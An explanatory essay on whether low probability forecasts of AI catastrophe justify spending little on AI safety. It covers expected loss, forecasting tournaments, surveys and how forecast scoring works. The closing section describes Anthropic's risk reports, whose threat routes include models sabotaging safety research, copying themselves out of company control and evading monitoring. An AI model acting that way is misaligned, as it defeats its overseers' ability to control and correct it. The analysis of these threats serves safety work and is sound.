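# Low-probability forecasts as arguments for inaction in AI safety spending

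## What is the argument from low probability?

The argument from low probability is the inference from "this disaster is unlikely" to "we need not spend on preventing it, or not yet." It is a common reason for declining to fund artificial intelligence (AI) safety and security, which is the work of making AI disasters rarer or less harmful. A thief might copy a powerful model, a terrorist group might use one to plan an attack, or a system might escape human control and kill a great many people. Companies that build AI, and the governments that oversee them, have to decide how much to spend on preventing such disasters before any have happened. Prevention takes money, staff and computing power, and it can delay products.

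The reasoning is sometimes good. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments do not worry much about alien invasion, and few people would call them reckless for it. Whether AI disasters belong in the same class depends on more than their probability.

### The premises and the four forms

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

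1. The disaster has a low probability.
2. If a disaster has a low probability, preventing it is not worth the cost, or not worth it yet.
3. The purpose of this programme is to prevent that disaster.
4. Therefore we need not pay for this programme, or not yet.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Public debate is mostly about premise 1, but premise 2 is weaker. It is false as a general rule because it leaves out the size of the loss and what the programme would achieve, though something like it may be true in a particular case. People defend premise 2, or avoid relying on it, in four ways: by arguing that the risk is negligible, that it is too low to act on yet, that other uses of the money rank higher, or that the probability estimate is too unreliable to act on.

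Some people claim that the risk is negligible. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS in September 2026 that there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world, as *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes an earlier attack by an industry group, the Chamber of Progress, on a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. The group said the bill dealt in "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". If the probability is zero, the argument succeeds, since no programme can lower it further. But zero is a much stronger claim than "very small", and people easily confuse the two. Huang did not conclude that safety spending is a waste. He called concerns about AI safety legitimate and wanted AI companies to put engineering resources into safety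 and verification.

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the legal scholar John McGinnis argues that the existential risks of AI, chiefly human extinction, "are not imminent and are not probable", and that regulation of them should therefore be "postponed to a time when regulators would enjoy greater knowledge", as Druzin and colleagues quote him. He also favours delay because he thinks that regulators could not tell dangerous research from harmless research, that national rules might strengthen rogue states, and that nobody could verify compliance with international rules. In the meantime, he wants governments to subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, partly to build up knowledge of the dangers.

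Druzin and colleagues answer with the precautionary principle of international environmental law, which holds that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, who said in 1991 of waiting for conclusive evidence on climate change, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The case for acting early depends largely on whether people will still be able to act later. Some critics of AI fears think they will, because people can always decline to build a dangerous system or switch it off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the "checkpoints" argument. They agree that people can intervene before a system far more capable than humans exists, but doubt that the later checkpoints would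 work once it does.

Other critics rank the risk below different problems. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that AI systems getting out of control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that focusing entirely on it drew attention from things that matter now. Swoboda and colleagues also examine a related argument "from human frailty". It holds that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as recklessness or malice, and that we already have other reasons to spend on curbing those failings, so there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligent system takes over. They reply that this conclusion does not follow, because someone may have to study the takeover scenarios to learn which failings are dangerous, and that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. The second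 point is fair for public debate but weaker inside one organisation with a fixed budget, where a dollar for one programme comes out of another. There the ranking argument can be sound, provided it compares how much harm each dollar prevents, not just how likely each harm is.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody knows the probability of extinction well enough to use it, rather than that the probability is low. In their view, forecasters have no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from, so the published figures are guesses, and governments should not restrict AI development based on guesses. Huang made a similar argument when the podcaster Ezra Klein presented him with an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang said, according to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*.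 Scribner adds that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess".

A bad estimate can be too low as well as too high. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if the forecasts are so poor, they cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues more broadly that policymakers have long acted on risks they could only estimate, such as pandemics and climate change. Where a technology carries a real chance of catastrophe, he recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He argues that uncertainty alone does not settle whether to regulate, and grants that regulation might still be unjustified if the innovation lost outweighs the harms prevented.

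Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that help on balance even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Like Huang and McGinnis, they are arguing against legal restrictions, whose costs fall on a whole industry. A company that uses their premise to reject a modest security programme is drawing a conclusion that none of them drew.

### From a probability to a decision

Four terms are enough to test the argument. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely an event is; 0.001, 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 are the same probability. Its horizon is the period it refers to, such as one year, ten years or "by 2100". A probability means little without its horizon, because a house, for example, is far less likely to burn down tonight than at some point in the next fifty years.

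Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over the possible losses. Suppose a firm faces a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 billion and a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion. Its expected loss is $10 million plus $100 million, or $110 million. This is the average loss across many firms in the same position, not an amount any one of them would lose. Expected loss makes it possible to compare likely small losses with unlikely large ones on one scale.

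Risk reduction is how much a given programme lowers the probability or the size of a loss. This is what the spending buys. If a programme costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *p* to *q*, it is worth buying when

*C* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

If the spending reduces the loss *L* from a disaster instead of its probability *p*, the expected saving is *p* times the reduction in *L*. In either case, a small *p* is not enough to show whether the expected saving is larger than the cost of the spending, because the comparison also depends on other quantities.

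Take a 1 in 1,000 chance, over ten years, of a $500 billion loss. The expected loss is $500 million. A company can buy a programme that costs $20 million in total over the same ten years:

| What the programme does | New probability | Expected saving | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the probability by a tenth | 9 in 10,000 | $50 million | Yes |
| Cuts the probability by a hundredth | 99 in 100,000 | $5 million | No |

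The disaster is equally unlikely in both rows, but the right decision is different. The programme costs $20 million, which is 4% of $500 million, so it breaks even if it removes 4% of the risk. A manager who wants to reject it therefore has to show that it would remove less than 4%, and pointing out that the chance of disaster is only 1 in 1,000 does not show this.

The probability still matters, because if the programme reliably removes a tenth of whatever risk there is, it stops being worth $20 million once the ten-year chance falls below 1 in 2,500. Below that threshold, the argument from low probability is correct about this programme, though perhaps not about a cheaper one.

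Advocates of spending can make the opposite mistake by assuming that the budget should equal the expected loss. A company that paid the full expected loss of $500 million to remove a tenth of the risk would be $450 million worse off on average. Even if the probability were 1 in 10 and the expected loss were $50 billion, a programme that did not reduce the expected loss would have no value.

Lee's open letter to policymakers, *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, comes close to this mistake. Lee compares about $800 billion of US military spending with about $0.1 billion for AI safety, and argues that anyone content with the ratio must believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk. If the military risk is equivalent to at most an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, the matching AI risk is at most 0.001%. Commenters objected that budgets should depend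 on what the money achieves. "It is not clear to me how to buy AI safety," one wrote. Lee had already stated in a footnote the assumption that extra money reduces both risks about equally well, and defends it by noting that even a 50% chance that it holds for AI would leave half the expected benefit. The arithmetic is right, but the 50% is an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it more than on any forecast of disaster.

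### What a bare number leaves out

A probability can mislead even when the person who gives it is careful and honest, because listeners fill in whatever the speaker leaves unstated.

People who cite these probabilities most often fail to specify the event. Swoboda and colleagues find that writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they were synonyms. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a title taken from the AI researcher Samuel Marks, asks what outcomes could be similarly bad to extinction. Reports of Hinton's views describe different events. Scribner reports his estimate of 10% to 20% as the chance of societal collapse. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that he called a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade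 "not unreasonable". These are different claims because a society can collapse without everyone dying.

Confusing the probability of extinction with the probability of other harms can be expensive. Imagine a company that puts the ten-year chance of extinction from its products at 1 in a million and the chance that someone steals its best model at 1 in 20. If a theft would cost $1 billion, the expected loss from theft alone is $50 million. A manager who refuses to pay for better security because "the risk is one in a million" is wrongly applying the probability of extinction to theft.

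Ignoring the period a forecast covers causes similar errors. A steady 1% chance each year comes to nearly 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century. Huang's 0% covered only the years to 2030. Constantin reports that in the same month Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next ten years at more than 10%. If that danger is the same every year, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is at least 4% and the two men disagree, but they could both be right if it all comes after 2030. The period matters for costs too. If the $20 million programme cost that much *every year*, it would cost $200 million over ten years, and a saving of $50 million would no longer justify it.

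A risk can also be low because somebody is already spending money on safeguards against it. Benthall treats risk as the product of a hazard's probability, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. Guards and monitoring reduce vulnerability, so someone who sees only the product cannot tell a weak hazard from a severe one behind good defences.

NASA, the US space agency, has in recent years spent $150 million a year on locating and tracking large asteroids, according to CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagined an estimate of the asteroid danger that already assumes people will divert any asteroid they find. That estimate might be near 0%, but it would be no reason to stop preparing, because stopping would raise the danger. The same holds in the worked example. Suppose the 1 in 1,000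 chance depends on an existing security team, and without the team it would be 1 in 200. Disbanding the team would then raise the expected loss from $500 million to $2.5 billion.

That reader thought the problem hopeless for AI. Companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that do what they ask, so nobody can say what the risk would be with no safety work at all. This is a real difficulty for forecasts about the whole world, but less of a problem for a company deciding whether to accept a single programme. The company needs to estimate only the probability with the programme and the probability without it, all else unchanged.

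## How low are the forecasts of AI catastrophe, and how reliable?

People who judge an AI disaster unlikely can cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3%. Surveys of AI researchers have produced even higher figures, though for a broader class of disasters.

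### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or "domain experts" on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They answered 172 questions in all, explained their answers to one another, and could earn money by persuading others.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the person who made it. The organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer. The hope is that careful people's answers will be close to the truth, so the best way to predict them is to work out the truth oneself. The method did as well as ordinary scoring when researchers tested it on forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, but no such test exists for questions about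 extinction.

The median answers on extinction from AI were as follows:

| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% (1 in 1,000,000) | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% (about 1 in 3,300) | 1.1% (about 1 in 90) | about 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% (about 1 in 260) | 3% (about 1 in 33) | about 8 |

The two groups' forecasts differed much more for the next few years than for the century as a whole. A company that plans five years ahead and looks for a forecast to match is therefore relying on the figures where the groups disagreed most.

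Disagreement within each group was wider than the gap between the medians. The middle half of the AI experts' answers for 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave answers so small that they look like zero on the organisers' chart. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, and among the rest of the 88, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% therefore doesn't represent a shared view.

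*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. A follow-up study by the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that have little to do with AI.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.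 Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question.

The project surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted more priority for safety research. The median was therefore at least 10%, apparently double the 2023 figure. The difference may be due as much to the wording of the question as to changed opinions, because 51% of respondents had already given at least 10% under one of the 2023 wordings.

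The tournament's figure is for extinction by 2100, whereas the survey question also covers permanent disempowerment and sets no date. Someone could consistently give 0.4% to extinction by 2100 and 5% to humanity losing control of its future at some point, so a company cannot treat the tournament's lower figure as a correction of the survey's.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard University, which used a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The average answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend a talk on AI risk are more worried about it than most, and a similar but smaller effect could raise the researchers' figures if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Selection could also lower the figures, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*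 (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

Critics have objected to the survey's question as well as its sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the survey framed extinction. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's method.

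Other surveys have asked about attitudes instead of probabilities. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, interprets the answers as suggesting that they are not concerned about it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher can give extinction a 10% probability and still worry more, day to day, about misinformation. Probabilities are more useful than worries for a spending decision, provided that the numbers people give reflect what they believe.

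### Percentages and odds

Some evidence suggests that many people do not. The tournament's organisers also put their questions to 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, close to the AI experts' 3%.

In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked for X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

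The likely explanation is anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards numbers they have just seen or are used to. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, and they hear odds in the millions when lotteries come up. But the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group everyday events as odds.

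The result shows that the graduates had no settled estimate, but it isn't evidence that either of their answers is right. It is less clear how far the result applies to experts, because the organisers did not try the second format on them. One institute employee, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. A critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times weaker on superforecasters and still change their estimates enormously.

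The tournament's median superforecaster gave 0.0001% for 2030, and its median AI expert gave 0.02%, so a percentage format did not stop either group from choosing very small numbers. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys were more like the graduates, in that they answered a questionnaire once, without months of discussion. Their medians fell on round numbers such as 5%. The finding about answer format is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the survey figures than to doubt the tournament's.

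The same effect could mislead a company that polls its own staff. If a safety programme breaks even at a 1 in 10,000 probability of catastrophe, staff who respond like the graduates would approve it when asked for a percentage and reject it when asked for odds.

### How the forecasts have turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI progress, and the forecasters had expected much less than happened. Three asked about scores on tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

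| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

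Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat the educated public, but the typical individual forecaster did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

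The most important result for the argument from low probability is that the correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. People usually prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3% because superforecasters have better records, but in this tournament they did not. The result doesn't support the experts' higher figure either, since the more accurate forecasters were no more worried than the others.

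Underestimating AI progress can still lower an estimate of extinction risk, because that estimate combines the probability that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity will exist by some date with the probability that such AI would cause extinction. Suppose that in 2022 someone put the first probability at 5% and the second at 2%, for a combined estimate of 0.1%. If the speed of progress since then persuades that person to raise the first to 50%, and the second stays the same, the combined estimate rises to 1%.

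The superforecasters did expect powerful AI to take longer than the experts did. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The experts gave 9%. The accuracy check is relevant to this first judgement, about timing, but offers almost no evidence about the second.

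Later forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

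Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94%. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. An institute panel was divided on the same milestone in 2025, with the upper quarter of its experts giving an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040 and the lower quarter giving 30%.

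Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with results on several tests. Forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They missed by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

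Forecasters can learn from such misses. Todd's early estimates were often about halfway between the older, slower trend in AI progress and the faster one seen since 2024, but the faster trend continued. He had corrected for this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate from then on. An estimate of extinction risk made in 2022 and never revised may still be based on the slower trend.

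### The case against using any of these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI. Better forecasts of progress would not satisfy them.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. Insurers do this with car accidents, and their estimates might vary by only about 20% depending on which drivers they compare. Political events are harder to forecast this way, but Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research introduced superforecasters, defends forecasting them too. A Greek exit from the euro would have had no precedent, but he argues that a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. For human extinction caused by AI, people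 have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these events shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and there is no comparable theory of either. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs, but these estimates don't cover whether people could control such an AI.

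That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record. The tournament's participants wrote long explanations of their answers, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that these contained the kind of speculation anyone might offer and no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes a similar complaint about the estimate of more than 10% that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September 2026. Shendruk reports Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" as one for 2030, which shortens its horizon by more than half.

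Some of the tournament's organisers conceded part of this before it began. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to the subject, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for long-run outcomes.

### Can a track record expose bad forecasts of rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long track record would not be enough to identify forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. Their argument depends on how forecasts are scored. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

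Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in a million, and one forecaster gives that figure while another gives 1%. The event almost certainly won't happen. If it doesn't, the second forecaster does worse by about 0.01 on the log score and 0.0001 on the Brier score. Luck on other questions easily hides differences that small.

In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G each predict a set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that. F is therefore the better forecaster. How many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of showing a better score than G?

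Write *ε* for G's minimum of 0.01. The calculation has four steps:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below *ε*, which make up a fraction *ε* of the total, or 1 in 100.
2. On those events F's average advantage is about the size of *ε* under the log score and *ε*² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to about *ε*² and *ε*³.
3. Luck makes each score vary, with a variance of about 0.1. Over *N* forecasts the random error in an average score is therefore about √(0.1/*N*).
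4. F's advantage becomes visible only when this error is smaller than the advantage itself. That requires *N* to be around 1/*ε*⁴ for the log score and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score.

With *ε* = 0.01, these are a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare risks, the error "is simply empirically undetectable."

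That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast *different* events, so luck affects each score independently. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out of the difference between two people's scores. If F and G forecast the same events, the calculation gives roughly 100,000 forecasts under either score. If every event has a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough.

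Larger forecasting errors are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is 1 in a million. If the 1% forecasts were right, we would expect about three of the events to happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Almost certainly none will happen, so 300 questions would be enough to give good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates.

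The opposite error, forecasting too low, can take longer to show. If the true probability of each event is 1 in 1,000, there is a 96% chance that none happens over 38 questions, the number that the tournament has resolved so far. The lowest forecasts score best when no event happens, so a forecaster who said 1 in a million would then outscore one who gave the correct figure. If one of the events does happen, the low forecast receives a severe penalty under the log score, and a forecast of exactly zero receives an infinite one.

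Narayanan and Kapoor see that penalty as a reason to expect inflated forecasts. A forecaster who is unsure between several small probabilities gets the best expected log score by reporting their average, which a few high possibilities can pull well above the median. Expected-loss calculations use the same average, so the objection is weaker for forecasts meant for budgeting. The penalty also could never be applied to a forecast about extinction, because no one would be left to score it.

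Their practical conclusion still holds after these corrections. Nobody has a record of hundreds of resolved questions about rare AI disasters, and a good record on rare events in politics or finance might not carry over to AI. But this problem comes from the lack of comparable events, which was already their first objection. It applies equally to forecasts of one in a million and forecasts of 10%.

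### Unreliable in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why estimates may be too high. For example, people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who already worry about extinction may be more drawn to forecasting. They acknowledge in a footnote that there are also reasons to expect estimates that are too low, but find them less persuasive and set them aside. When a reader objected that uncertainty could also mean the risk is higher than estimated, they replied, in effect, that campaigners must defend their high estimates because they are using them to justify laws that restrict what people may do. If anyone proposed restrictions based on low estimates, those estimates would need the same scrutiny.

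This is a reasonable rule for governments. It rests on the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The rule gives a company no reason to refuse to spend its own money on safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasts "may be helpful to companies and other private decision makers".

Their scepticism undermines the first premise of the argument from low probability, that the disaster is unlikely. A manager who says "nobody knows the risk" can no longer claim that it is low, because "the risk is one in a million" is also a forecast and needs grounds. It is inconsistent to reject a high estimate for this reason and keep a low one. The manager could still decline to fund the programme for other reasons, for example because it would not work.

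There is now little reason to choose the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3%, or the reverse, because a check on the tournament found the two groups equally accurate overall and the experts ahead on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in 2024 before that check, say that if one trusts these estimates at all, it should be the forecasters', because past research found that subject experts predict less well. Anyone using the tournament's forecasts should see whether their decision would be the same at both figures. For 2030, the corresponding range is 1 in a million to 1 in 5,000, and many more decisions would depend on which figure is used.

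Narayanan and Kapoor do think governments can use forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or effects on jobs, because people can check those forecasts and learn which forecasters to trust. But they warn about how the milestones are defined. In 2024, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in exams on mathematics, physics and computer science.

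Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude from this that governments should do nothing. They want policymaking to respond better to new evidence, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. They prefer policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader who raised the objection about uncertainty accepted that test but thought the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

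## How do AI companies use low risk ratings?

AI companies rate the risks of their own products in words, such as "low" or "very low", and seldom publish a probability of disaster. They use these ratings to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to continue development. Anthropic issued a series of such ratings between October 2025 and August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed several of them.

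### Anthropic's ratings from October 2025 to August 2026

The series began with a practice run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting started. It rated as "very low, but not fully negligible" the risk that the model would act harmfully on its own initiative, for example by tampering with safety research, in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It is called a "risk report" because it describes the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the risk met a level fixed in advance.

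In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extended the exercise to four threats, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model:

| Threat | Rating | Main safeguards at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible | Monitoring, security controls, tests for dangerous goals |
| AI that automates research and so speeds it up dangerously | Very low | Monitoring of research abilities, tests for dangerous goals |
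| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | For stronger models: filters on conversations, vetting of exempt users, controls against theft |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Monitoring of the models' abilities |

A report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated the model's overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

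The next full report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating for sabotage, which it now called "misalignment in high-stakes settings", from "very low" to "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's argument still supported "very low" for the dangers it had analysed, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic also raised its rating for automated research to "low". According to a news story on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its most concrete tests had stopped showing improvements in the models.

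Anthropic also revised its February verdict on chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for the eleven months until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover about 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models. Anthropic later used a model to search those exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests.

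Anthropic wrongly assumed in its February rating that the filters were working. Being wrong about its own safeguards is a different error from misjudging what a model can do or how many people want to misuse it. The search suggests that little harm resulted. Still, a rating that depends on safeguards needs evidence that they are switched on and that they work.

### How sub-claims add up to a rating

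For the pilot, Bowman and colleagues relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They then separately assessed nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model planting weaknesses in code or copying itself out of the company's control.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a more formal structure. It deals with misalignment, which roughly means behaviour or hidden reasoning that a reasonable person would object to if they fully understood it. Total risk is a sum of three parts: the risk from eight listed routes to catastrophe, the risk from routes that nobody listed, and the risk from misalignment that somebody builds in on purpose. For the listed routes, Anthropic adds up three types of misalignment:

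*R* = Σ (*P* × *H* × *U*)

Here *P* is the probability that a given type occurs, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This is the expected loss with the effect of the safeguards written in separately. Anthropic then argues for a verbal value for the various parts:

| Type of misalignment | Occurrence or expected harm | Chance that safeguards stop catastrophic harm |
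|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations only | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The formula is correct by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, but that does not make its terms measurable. It does limit how low the total can be rated, since a sum of risks cannot be smaller than its largest part. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", so by its own reasoning the total could not have been "very low".

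Many of these values depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's monitoring. If that claim is wrong, several terms rise together. As an invented example, if there is a 1% chance of a dangerous form of misalignment and safeguards would miss 10% of the harm, the product of *P* and *U* is 0.1%. If the model can hide what it is doing, the chance of misalignment might be 10%, because past tests are less reassuring, and safeguards might miss 80% of the harm, because monitoring catches less. The product is then 8%, which is 80 times as large. Anthropic acknowledges this dependence and lists stronger covert capabilities than expected among the report's limitations.

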